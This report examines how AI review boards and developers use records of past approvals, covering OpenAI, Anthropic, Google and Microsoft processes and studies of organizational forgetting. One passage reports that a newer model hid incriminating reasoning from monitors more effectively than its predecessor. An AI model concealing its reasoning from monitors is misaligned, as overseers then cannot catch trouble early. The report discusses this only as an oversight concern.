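# Using Records of Past AI Approvals to Keep Risk Decisions Consistent

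## What an AI approval is and why later reviews diverge from it

An AI approval is a decision that an AI model, product or use may go ahead, with or without conditions. AI developers make these decisions before releasing a model. Companies that buy AI or build it into their products make them before launching a feature or starting a new use. Larger organizations usually have a written policy for approvals, people who apply it, and some record of their decisions, ranging from a long report to one line in a spreadsheet.

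Over time, a board may refuse a product it once approved, with nobody sure whether the product got riskier, the board got stricter, or the policy came to be read differently. Past approvals are an obvious place to look for the reason. We need to find out whether they can reveal such unannounced changes and whether they can also keep later reviews consistent.

In this report, the *reviewed model* is the AI model whose release or use the reviewers are deciding. A *reviewing model* is an AI model that makes that decision or advises on it.

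### Who approves, and what they approve

The approvals that get the most attention are releases of new models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend anything from deployment to further testing or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's written policy on severe risks, the company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the release's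 extra safeguards, including monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have the model use tools.

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can proceed (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The board and a separate trust must also agree if the case for deployment relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. On November 30, 2026, the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

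Product features are more routine and far more numerous. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, for example to decide whether a new feature needs particular safeguards for sensitive user data. Protti (2026), the Meta executive in charge of the program, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI now does a first pass and human experts check it. That makes the AI a reviewing model in the sense above.

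Finally, a developer may approve what a particular customer does with a model that is already on the market. Organizations that want to use Claude for security work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. By default, an approval covers only internal use, which includes work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and bug bounty research (finding and reporting flaws for a reward) that it does independently and not for a client. A firm that wants to do the same work for clients has to apply again, even though the model and the customer are the same, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*.

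### Three causes of divergence

Suppose that in March a bank's three-person review board approves a model that drafts replies to customers' letters, on condition that a clerk reads each draft before it goes out. In October another branch asks to use the model for the same job, under the same product name and with the same condition, and the board refuses.

Any of the following could have happened in between:

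| What changed | Events between March and October | What the bank should do about the March approval |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewed model | The vendor updated it. In tests the March version invented a refund in 1 of 200 drafts, the October version in 9 of 200. | Find out which version the first branch is running now. If it is the new one, the approval covers a model that is no longer in use. |
| The reviewers | Two of the three members left, and a reviewing model now drafts the board's recommendations. The new board finds 1 bad draft in 200 unacceptable. | Decide which board's tolerance for error the bank actually wants. The product is exactly as risky as before. |
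| The rule or its reading | The policy forbids "automated financial advice". The board used to think a clerk's check took a reply outside that phrase. After a complaint it stopped thinking so. | Reopen it. The first branch is now doing something that the board believes the policy forbids. |

Readers can't tell from "approved" or "refused" alone why a later review reached a different decision, and the remedies for different causes have almost nothing in common. Nothing may have changed between the reviews, and the case may have been so close to the line that the same three people might have decided either way on a different day.

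Matching outcomes are not much more informative. If the board had approved the October request, that could have meant that nothing had changed, or that the model had become worse and the board had become lenient enough to approve it anyway.

The difficulty is easy to put in symbols. Write a decision as *d* = *f*(*m*, *r*, *w*), where *m* is the reviewed model together with its intended use, *r* the reviewers and *w* the written rule as they read it. Two past decisions supply two values of *d*, and any of the three inputs may have moved between them. To blame one input, an investigator has to hold the other two fixed, and that is possible only if somebody stored the facts and versions at the time. (Replay, in which reviewers decide stored cases again with the old outcome hidden, is an attempt to do this deliberately.)

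In real organizations the causes of divergence tend to occur together, as they did with OpenAI's Astra model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI was holding Astra back because internal evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than four weeks later, it released the model. OpenAI attributes the release to the safeguards, which means that the thing under review had changed. But the reviewers and the rule were also changing that summer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had shut down the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team, but not that separate senior staff now own areas such as biological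 and cyber risk. By August 18 the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's explanation is probably right, since the August decision named safeguards as the condition for going ahead, but nobody could have worked that out from a record showing only that the model was held back in August and released in September.

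A new version of a reviewed model can be better in some respects and worse in others. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to put incriminating information there for a monitor to find. A company that had approved Sol for a sensitive job mainly because staff could read its reasoning and catch trouble early could not rely on the same argument for Astra, even though Astra behaved better.

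Meta's program shows how completely the reviewers can change. Until 2025, people did almost all of the work in its privacy and integrity reviews. Then NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) disclosed internal plans to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, with product teams in most cases getting an "instant decision" after filling in a questionnaire. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing those that no human assessed. The change matters for anyone who later compares approvals from the two periods. Replacing one reviewing model with another can also shift every decision that depends on it on the same day, whereas a human board carries on much as before when one member leaves.

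As for rules, Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and in early December it still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current. Some of the revisions would change an outcome on identical facts. Under the 2023 version, a model that crossed the threshold for copying itself and operating autonomously automatically triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024, the same capability triggered further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but no automatic upgrade. The February 2026 rewrite went further. The original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry,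 which it does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of the policy and logging the differences, so a later reviewer can look up revisions like these. *Drift* is unannounced change over time in the reviewed model, in how reviewers decide, or in how they read a rule. The same policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making judgment calls about what its words mean, but it does not require a public log of those calls. The interpretation could therefore change considerably while the text stayed the same. Any policy that people have to interpret has this gap somewhere, not just Anthropic's.

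### Consistency and correctness

Reviewers are consistent when they reach the same decision in cases that are alike in the relevant respects, and correct when the facts and the rule support their decision. They can easily be consistent without being correct. For example, a board's intake form might never ask where a tool stores its users' prompts, and the board might approve twenty tools in a row that all keep confidential prompts on an insecure server. Those approvals are consistent, but all twenty are mistaken. If a new member then asks about storage and the board refuses the twenty-first tool for the same flaw, the refusal is correct even though it is inconsistent with the earlier approvals.

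Common-law courts sometimes follow earlier decisions they believe to be wrong, and philosophers of law have long debated this practice. One defense is that fairness requires equal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* rejects that defense where the earlier decision was a mistake: "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." Someone who won a case they should have lost was lucky, and the next person has no claim to the same luck. The argument from equality works much better when more than one outcome would have been acceptable. In those cases the earlier decision-maker made no error, and choosing a different permissible option for the next applicant without a reason would be unfair.

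The remaining reason to follow even a mistaken decision is predictability. People can plan better if they can work out in advance how a case will be decided. This seems a good reason when a product team wants to know whether to spend three months building something, but a weak one when the mistake was approving a dangerous model.

Developers know that they wrongly approve some requests and wrongly refuse others. In *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic says it expects to reject some eligible applicants to its security program by mistake, and it offers an appeals process. A reviewer who used those mistaken refusals as precedents would repeat the errors. Comparing old and new decisions can reveal disagreements, but reviewers need evidence from outside the archive to tell which decision was right, such as an incident, a new test or a successful appeal.

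### What precedent adds to a written policy

A *precedent*, as the word applies to AI approvals, is a past decision that a later reviewer must follow or give a reason for not following. This obligation separates precedent from ordinary experience. People consult their own past choices, but usually as a shortcut to the right answer, and they drop the shortcut once they doubt it. Institutions often treat an earlier decision as a constraint whether or not they still think it was correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Under the definition used here, the constraint is fairly mild, because a reviewer may depart from an old approval by giving a reason.

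Records of past approvals are useful even when there is a policy, because sooner or later a case arises that the policy's wording does not settle. Anthropic, for example, wanted a threshold that a model would cross once AI was dramatically speeding up AI research. It revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, after staff had raised a case that the wording did not settle. In that case, AI progress as a whole is steady or even slowing, but would be far slower still without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue rather than accelerate, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

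Anthropic could answer by amending the text, since the question concerned one important threshold in a short policy. An organization with thousands of reviews a year cannot call a board meeting for each ambiguous phrase. In the bank's case, someone had to decide whether a letter that a clerk has glanced at is "automated". Once the board has decided and written down why, the next reviewer can start from an answer tied to specific facts. Without that record, the next reviewer will have to decide again from scratch and may well reach a different answer, even though neither decision breaks the policy.

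### Where the methods come from

Software engineers record design choices in architecture decision records. Each is a short document that describes the circumstances of a single choice, the choice made and the consequences the team expected. When a team reverses a choice, it usually adds a new record and marks the old one as superseded, so that the earlier reasoning stays readable.

Research on organizational forgetting examines how firms and public bodies lose knowledge when experienced people leave, procedures fall out of use, or files remain after everyone who understood them has gone. With approvals, the reason for a decision is most likely to be lost, because an outcome such as "approved with conditions" is easy to store and looks complete without the reason.

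The common law, used in England, the United States and elsewhere, has the most developed practice of deciding new cases by looking to old ones. Its courts have worked out which part of a decision binds later judges, when a new case differs enough to come out differently, and who may declare an old decision wrong. These rules deal with consistency between judges and were not designed to detect gradual change in the judges themselves. Experiments that show past cases to people and language models provide better evidence of that kind of change.

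## Review boards that already use their past decisions

Google and Microsoft have built review programs that use earlier decisions to help settle later ones, and both have published a few cases. Most of the detail comes from the companies' own accounts, which are better evidence of how the reviews were supposed to work than of what reviewers did in practice.

### Google's "case law process"

Google adopted a set of AI Principles in 2018 and founded a central team to put them into practice. The principles set goals, such as avoiding unfair bias, and ruled out a few kinds of application, such as weapons. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, a review has four steps:

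1. *Intake.* Any team can ask for advice. The reviewers work out which principles the project touches.
2. *Analysis.* They weigh the likely benefits and harms, consult internal experts on subjects such as privacy and security, and apply precedents, which Google compares to case law.
3. *Decision.* They decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the answer could affect several products, a council of senior executives decides instead. The decision can become a new precedent.
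4. *Adjustment.* The reviewers recommend tests and safeguards, and the team changes the project.

The summary doesn't explain which decisions become precedents or whether reviewers must give a reason for departing from one. If they don't have to, Google's precedents were closer to worked examples than to legal precedents.

Google's example of a precedent is facial recognition. In 2018, reviewers at Google Cloud proposed not offering a general-purpose facial recognition service until the company had worked through important technical and policy questions. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the executive council agreed and advised the team to focus on narrow products. The council later approved the team's tool for identifying celebrities in film and television footage.

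The new product differed from the refused one in ways relevant to the original worry. According to Google Cloud, a customer had to pass a manual review showing that it was an established media company or a partner of one, and could use the tool only on professionally produced video. Google also provided an opt-out form. While designing the product, it had commissioned BSR, an organization that advises businesses on human rights, to assess facial recognition in the media industry. A lawyer would say that the council *distinguished* the 2018 refusal, meaning that it declined to follow it because the new case differed in a way that mattered. The council could do so because the refusal had included a reason and a hint about what might be acceptable.

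Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* gives more general guidance based on this experience. Reviewers consider the intended use, notice and consent, data handling, the model's performance, and the user interface. The page also distinguishes detecting a face in a picture from recognizing whose it is, and calls for higher accuracy in a feature that unlocks a phone than in an app that matches selfies to old paintings.

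For credit scoring, Google Cloud replaced case-by-case decisions with a general rule. Its product reviewers decided in 2019 that a credit product built with the methods and data of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race, and they reached the same conclusion in mid-2020. Meanwhile, a second committee of four senior executives, who all had to agree, was considering individual customers' requests for custom credit tools and turned many of them down. Google Cloud then paused development of such tools until it could mitigate the risks. A general rule is easier to apply than a set of past cases, but it loses detail. The committee turned down "many" requests, so it presumably approved some, and the pause doesn't preserve what was different about those.

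Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a decision that Google partly reversed. Reviewers of two image generators, Parti and Imagen, were worried about deepfakes and pornography, and Google at first blocked the models from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces, but still kept Imagen from the public, partly because of the stereotypes in its pictures. Competition may well have prompted Google to reconsider, but readers of the account can also judge whether the new test result justified the change.

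Google's staff combined patterns from what the company called its "growing library of cases" with outside research and expert advice to write guidelines for difficult areas. Under the surveillance guidelines, reviewers consider the end use, then who the user is, then possible safeguards. Reviewers used a trial version to assess Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images in nearly real time, and decided that its benefits outweighed its potential harms.

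Reviewers could also draw on fictional cases written by employees on an ethics fellowship. These are good for practice, but nobody had to launch or cancel anything because of them, so reviewers need to know which cases in the collection are real.

### What is left of Google's process in 2026

The central team did hundreds of reviews in 2022. It did more than 500 in 2023, according to OODA Loop, which cited a Wired report. In 2024 the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left the role, and Google moved 90% of the team to a trust and safety group in its global affairs division (Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*).

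Other groups continued the reviews. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews of AI launches, guided by principles that the company revised in 2025. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves new models, while products go through central risk reviews and several specialized forums. The report describes who conducts these reviews and what they check, but does not mention earlier cases. In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a separate AI responsibility team of about 90 people was also about to leave DeepMind for global affairs. Some inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models.

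Google still reviews launches against its principles, but it is unclear whether reviewers still use its library of past decisions. The team that built the library has mostly dispersed, and some of those decisions may be based on wording that Google has since changed.

### Microsoft's search for an earlier answer

Microsoft trains its employees to report proposed uses of AI that could deny someone an important service such as housing or insurance, cause physical or psychological harm, or infringe human rights. According to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who links local staff with the central governance teams, then gathers the facts and checks past cases for guidance on a similar scenario. If there is none, or if the case needs more expertise, the champ takes it to a panel called the Sensitive Uses Working Group. Harder cases can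 go on to Aether, the company's AI ethics committee, and finally to senior leadership.

In this arrangement, precedent may matter most before the panel meets. If the champ finds an old case and considers it close enough, the panel may never see the new one. This saves time and probably makes routine answers more uniform. But a champ who overlooks an important difference will apply the wrong precedent without the panel noticing. Anyone auditing such a system should therefore check a sample of the champ's searches for precedent as well as the panel's decisions.

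Discussions in Microsoft's Aether Committee include "consideration of precedent" from earlier cases, according to *Aether Committee*, an account on the website of Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who co-founded and chaired the committee. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI now runs the reviews.

In Microsoft's worked example, a law enforcement agency asked for facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The champ took all three requests to the panel, which decided each one separately.

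The panel refused the use in traffic stops because it thought neither the technology nor its surroundings were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. Misidentifying someone on the street can lead to a wrongful arrest, and Microsoft cites research showing that AI misidentifies women and minorities more often. The agency dropped that part of the plan. The panel supported a proof of concept for the two prison uses, with conditions. People had to keep appropriate control over the system, the agency had to train the staff working with it, and the two sides had to be able to exchange feedback. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft about any deployment beyond these uses.

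A later champ who searched for "facial recognition, police" would find one refusal and two approvals, all for the same customer and much the same technology. The champ could use those results only with the reasons for each decision, which concern the setting and the harm an error could cause. Microsoft called the traffic-stop use "premature", which suggests that the refusal should not be permanent, but its account gives no error rate or other test for deciding when to allow the use.

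The exact request the panel refused is less clear. Microsoft first describes it as checking drivers' identities and later as identifying "persons of interest", which can be quite different tasks. Checking a driver against the photograph on a license compares one face with one picture, while looking for persons of interest compares that face with everyone on a list, which creates many more chances for a false match. Google treats authentication and mass identification as separate contexts that call for different considerations. If the police came back asking only for the license check, a champ who had only Microsoft's published account could not tell whether the refusal applied. The internal file is presumably more precise, but a summary written for later use can easily leave the request unclear in this way.

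The program has grown quickly. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company supported more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews from July 2025 through June 2026, roughly a quarter of the just over 1,900 submissions it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other software that acts with some autonomy, and the prison cases are unlikely to help much with those. In 2025 Microsoft started a separate program to give teams early guidance on new capabilities that its formal policies may not address yet, such as agents that operate a computer.

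In the same twelve months, Microsoft also handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. In these reviews, employees answer a small set of factual questions, and an automatic system sends them to the matching requirements. Two teams that give the same answers should get the same requirements, without anyone having to remember an earlier case. But the system cannot respond to differences that the questions don't cover.

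### Records at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Developers of the most advanced models write long documents about their release decisions but do not organize them as cases for later reviewers to follow.

Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and some used only internally. It lists the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about each model's abilities and behavior, and the safeguards in place on a stated date. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and why.

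In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss noteworthy cases where it changed or departed from a safeguard described in the previous report, and how they affected the level of risk. If it began using a powerful model internally between reports, it must also explain how it decided to do so and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. The second requirement is close to a scheduled check on old approvals, but it applies only to internal deployments that no Risk Report would otherwise cover.

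Anthropic issues its Risk Reports on a schedule rather than for each release, and it expects to analyze similar models together. To learn why the company approved a model in May, a reader might therefore need a Risk Report from March, a separate analysis from the launch, and the next report's account of what had changed. The public versions may also omit material, though Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to share the full text with at least 200 employees.

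Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behavior by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the document defining how Anthropic's models should behave. These logs would be excellent evidence of which version a team tested and when someone changed a setting. They would include a reviewer's reason for accepting a risk only if the reviewer had written it down somewhere the logs covered.

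OpenAI's 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework calls for a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. Google published a similar document with its Gemini 3 model, explaining how it tested the model against the thresholds in its safety policy and why it judged the release safe. These documents contain the facts and reasons that a precedent needs, but it is unclear whether reviewers at either company consult them when they assess the next model.

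### Boards in other organizations

Outside the big technology companies, review boards are common in health care and finance. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) is based on interviews held between July and September 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight of them said their organization had a board that reviewed algorithms. The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately chose a wide range of workplaces, so the interviews show how varied such boards can be but not how common each kind is.

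Five of the eight boards could stop a project. They decided by majority vote, unanimous vote, consensus or the ruling of two co-chairs. The other three could only advise. A product team can ignore an advisory board, so anyone learning from that board's files may find a "no" for a product that went ahead.

Some boards with a dozen or more members delegated reviews to subcommittees of three or four, so different people on the same board may review similar tools. Review times also varied widely. One financial firm could approve a low-risk model almost instantly, while one health organization took more than a year to review tools that worked with patients' electronic records.

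Nearly all the interviewees had trouble defining success. Some counted reviews, approvals, registered tools or overdue findings. Others wanted to count the problems reviewers caught before deployment, and one suggested avoiding lawsuits as a measure. No one gave a threshold for success, and none of the measures Hadley and colleagues list concerns whether a board treats similar cases alike.

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), the historian Laura Stark drew on observations of meetings of ethics boards, the committees that approve studies on human subjects. She found that members relied on "local precedents", her term for their own board's earlier decisions about studies that seemed similar. A board could therefore be fairly consistent with its own past decisions, while another board working under the same federal rules treated the same study differently.

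Something similar is likely at a company with several boards. In 2021 Google had separate committees for its cloud products, its hardware and its health work. Each could have settled on its own tolerance for bias and had past cases to support it. Google dealt with this risk through the executive council, which took the most complex and "precedent-setting" cases and made policy across products. Letting boards read each other's files is simpler, but it works only if they describe their cases in the same terms.

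### What the law requires developers to keep

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories keep technical documentation on a model for at least ten years after its release. For models that pose what the law calls systemic risk, they also keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years, and reports of serious incidents for at least five. Because the minimum period for incident reports is shorter, a company could delete the report of an incident that proved an approval wrong while still keeping the record of that approval.

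The code also has signatories record the reason, version and date whenever they revise their safety framework. An investigator comparing two decisions can then check whether both were made under the same version.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. These rules are aimed at companies that develop advanced models, so a bank that approves a letter-writing tool has to follow its own regulators' rules or decide for itself how long to keep the approval file.

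A developer could meet all these retention periods without any reviewer ever opening the files. The laws make it more likely that evidence will exist if something goes wrong, but they don't require anyone to consult an old approval before granting a new one.

### The missing measure of consistency

Google has published how many reviews it carried out, and Microsoft publishes how many cases it handled and what they were about. Readers can't tell from these figures whether reviewers decided similar cases the same way.

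A more useful figure would be the number of pairs of similar cases that had different outcomes and no recorded reason for the difference. Suppose an organization found 100 pairs of similar cases in its archive, and the outcomes matched in 80. If the reviewers had recorded a relevant difference between the cases in 15 of the other 20 pairs, five contradictions would be unexplained. Someone other than the original reviewers would have to choose the pairs, preferably without seeing the outcomes, because it is easy to decide that two cases were never really alike once you know they were decided differently.

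Matching decisions can still be wrong, but the board could start by reviewing the five contradictions, and repeating the exercise each year would show whether the number was rising. Outsiders cannot do this for Google or Microsoft because they have only the few cases the companies chose to publish.

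## How organizations forget why they decided

Even a complete archive of approvals holds only part of what a review board knows. Suppose someone asks the bank's board why it required a clerk to read every drafted letter. The approval record lists the requirement but not the reason, so a member who remembers the meeting has to explain it. Once she leaves, the board can no longer answer the question.

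### Where organizations keep what they know

Management researchers call this kind of knowledge *organizational memory*. Most of them start from a 1991 article by Walsh and Ungson, which more than 300 later articles had cited by the time of *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*. Walsh and Ungson's definition, which Quotewise reproduces, is "stored information from an organization's history" that people can use in present decisions. Nobody stores this information centrally. As Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* explains, it is scattered over five places, and all five exist in an AI review program:

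- *Individuals.* A reviewer remembers that a vendor once gave evasive answers about its training data.
- *Culture.* Everyone on the board has roughly the same idea of what "low-risk" means, though nobody has defined it.
- *Transformations*, meaning procedures and formal systems. The intake form asks where a tool stores prompts because an earlier tool stored them badly.
- *Structures*, meaning roles. The head of security must sign off on anything that reads email.
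- *Ecology*, meaning the physical workplace. Reviewers who sit next to the engineers hear about problems that never reach a form.

The list leaves out an organization's own files and databases, which are an obvious addition for approvals.

A lesson can survive in one of these places after it has vanished from the others. The question about prompt storage may stay on the form for years after the last person who remembers the incident has left. The question still works, but a new manager who wants a shorter form could easily mistake it for clutter and delete it.

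### Four kinds of forgetting

Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, studied international business alliances to find out how and why organizations forget. They sorted what they saw into types. One distinction, which they also explain in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, is whether the forgetting is accidental or deliberate. The other, in Flevy's summary, is between entrenched knowledge, which sits in durable things such as databases and routines, and new knowledge, which so far exists only in a few people's heads or in a makeshift team. Combining the two gives four types:

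| Type | What happens | Example from AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory decay | An organization accidentally loses entrenched knowledge. | After an early failure, reviewers always tested chatbots in Spanish as well as English. The person who ran the Spanish tests changes jobs, and the tests lapse. |
| Failure to capture | It accidentally loses new knowledge before anyone makes it permanent. | Three reviewers spend a week working out why a coding agent is safe if it can only read files. They record "approved" and move on. |
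| Unlearning | It deliberately drops entrenched knowledge. | A board stops accepting vendors' own accuracy scores, which it had relied on for years. |
| Avoiding bad habits | It deliberately keeps a new practice from taking hold. | A partner company's reviewers wave through anything a competitor already sells. The board works with them but refuses to copy this. |

The alliances were exploratory cases, so they don't show how common each type of forgetting is. For approvals, failure to capture the reason is probably the hardest type to notice, because a record can look complete without one. If people stop running a test, someone may ask where the results are.

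### A model of fading experience

Economists have mostly measured forgetting in factories, where output is easy to count. They begin with the *learning curve*, the observation that each unit takes less labor to make as a firm gains experience. In the traditional version, experience is the total number of units the firm has made, so a plane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month.

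Argote, Beckman and Epple changed this in a 1990 study of American shipyards in the Second World War. In their version, this month's usable experience is a retained share of last month's, plus whatever is new:

*E*ₜ = *k* × *E*ₜ₋₁ + *n*ₜ

Here *E* is usable experience, *n* is new experience and *k* is the share that survives from one month to the next. If an organization stops work for a year, the share it keeps is *k* multiplied by itself twelve times, so a modest-looking difference in *k* has a large effect. The organization keeps about 61% of its experience if *k* is 0.96, but only about 3% if *k* is 0.75.

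If work is steady, experience levels off at *n*/(1 − *k*), where the monthly gain equals the monthly loss. A board that decides ten cases a month would level off at 250 cases' worth of experience at the 96% rate, and at 40 at the 75% rate. If the company then froze new approvals for six months, the board would have about 196 cases' worth left at the 96% rate, and about 7 at the 75% rate.

The model treats all cases as interchangeable, which is a serious simplification for a review board because forgetting the reason for one important refusal could do more harm than forgetting the reasons for fifty routine approvals.

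### The dispute over ships and aircraft

The wartime shipbuilding study estimated monthly retention at roughly 75%. The 96% estimate comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, which used the same equation to study the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984.

Benkard had the labor hours for nearly every plane. Hours per plane fell as expected until plane 112, which took about a sixth as much labor as the first. They then rose again, which the traditional learning curve can't explain. When Benkard changed the model to let experience fade, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters. He estimated that the experience lost in a year without production would raise the labor needed for the next plane by about 36%.

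Benkard thought the cause was mainly the workforce. Orders were erratic, and Lockheed often couldn't get back the workers it had laid off. Under the union contract, senior workers could also "bump" junior ones out of their jobs, so a single vacancy might move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. He tested other explanations, including a strike in late 1977, the cost of speeding up production, and the prices of labor and materials, but none fitted as well. He had no data on individual workers, so he couldn't tell how much of the loss came from people forgetting and how much from people leaving.

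Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, disagreed. Two of the three had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker, in the 1980s and knew firsthand what a slow production line looks like. As Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they began with strikes, when line workers are away but supervisors and managers keep building planes. At both companies, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. They took this as a sign that workers lose some skill while they are away, but the organization retains its knowledge.

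They then built a model that included parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft, whose owners may demand parts from unfinished planes. The model closely tracked the costs of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 without needing organizational forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had found.

Neither side has settled the L-1011 case. Benkard allowed for the price of materials but not for whether parts arrived, and Kleiner and colleagues used a proxy for shortages because they had no Lockheed data on them. The strike evidence is also weaker than it looks. Strikers return to their old jobs, but many laid-off workers never do, so a firm could get through a strike easily and still lose a lot of knowledge in layoffs.

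The shipyard estimate has held up less well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources in the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and possibly none. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) showed that estimates of learning at the yards changed once he included investment in equipment, and that part of the gain in speed came with a loss of quality.

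The 75% rate has little support left, and 96% may be too pessimistic even for aircraft. The critics accept that individuals forget, and Kleiner and colleagues still give organizational forgetting a small role. The equation is still useful for working out what would follow from a given rate, but nobody should use a shipyard's rate to calculate how much a review board has forgotten.

Thompson's and Kleiner's objections apply to review boards too. If a board becomes slower and less consistent after two members leave, it may have lost their experience, or it may have received harder cases that month. A board that gets faster may have learned something, or it may be checking less.

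### Forgetting in work that depends on judgment

Reviewing an AI product has little in common with building aircraft. Studies of other kinds of work show lower rates of knowledge loss, at least where people write a lot down.

*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality initiatives at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Every year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from ordinary experience and 13% of those from deliberate initiatives. They kept more of what they had learned when it was built into technology than when it was held in routines or by people. Gains from improving a production process faded, unlike those from quality assurance.

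*Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* reports almost no forgetting over seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. This is only one firm, but its work resembles a review board's more than factory work does. Knowledge may have lasted there partly because engineers produce drawings and calculations that a colleague can pick up later.

The most worrying result for reviewers comes from medicine. The US military sends its doctors on combat deployments more or less at random, so researchers could compare their work before and after a gap in normal practice. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* reports that patients' readmission rates rose by 48% in the first two months after a surgeon returned. Surgeons were back to normal within six months, but obstetricians performed more cesarean sections for up to nine months, which the researchers interpret as a deeper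 change in clinical judgment.

A reviewer who returns from a long assignment elsewhere could have drifted in the same way, even if the rule and the product haven't changed. Her colleagues would probably notice if she had forgotten how to run a test, but they might not notice that she now demanded more evidence than before, because each of her decisions would look reasonable on its own.

People can also forget how to do a task when they stop practicing it. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study with 31 usable subjects and breaks of up to 114 days, found that people forgot much of a task made up of separate steps, but may have lost almost nothing of one that needed continuous control, like riding a bicycle. Most reviews are made up of separate steps, so reviewers may forget how to do them after a long break.

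### What leaves when people leave

The best evidence on staff departures comes from ambulance crews, because researchers could follow each worker. David and Brachet (2011) used records of about 613,000 trauma calls in Mississippi to reconstruct each paramedic's history in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

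Ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one three-month period to the next, so about a quarter of it was left after a year. David and Brachet found that about 77% of past experience still counted three months later for paramedics who stayed, compared with 37% for those who left. They attributed 62% of the forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills, assuming that a complete beginner replaced an average paramedic.

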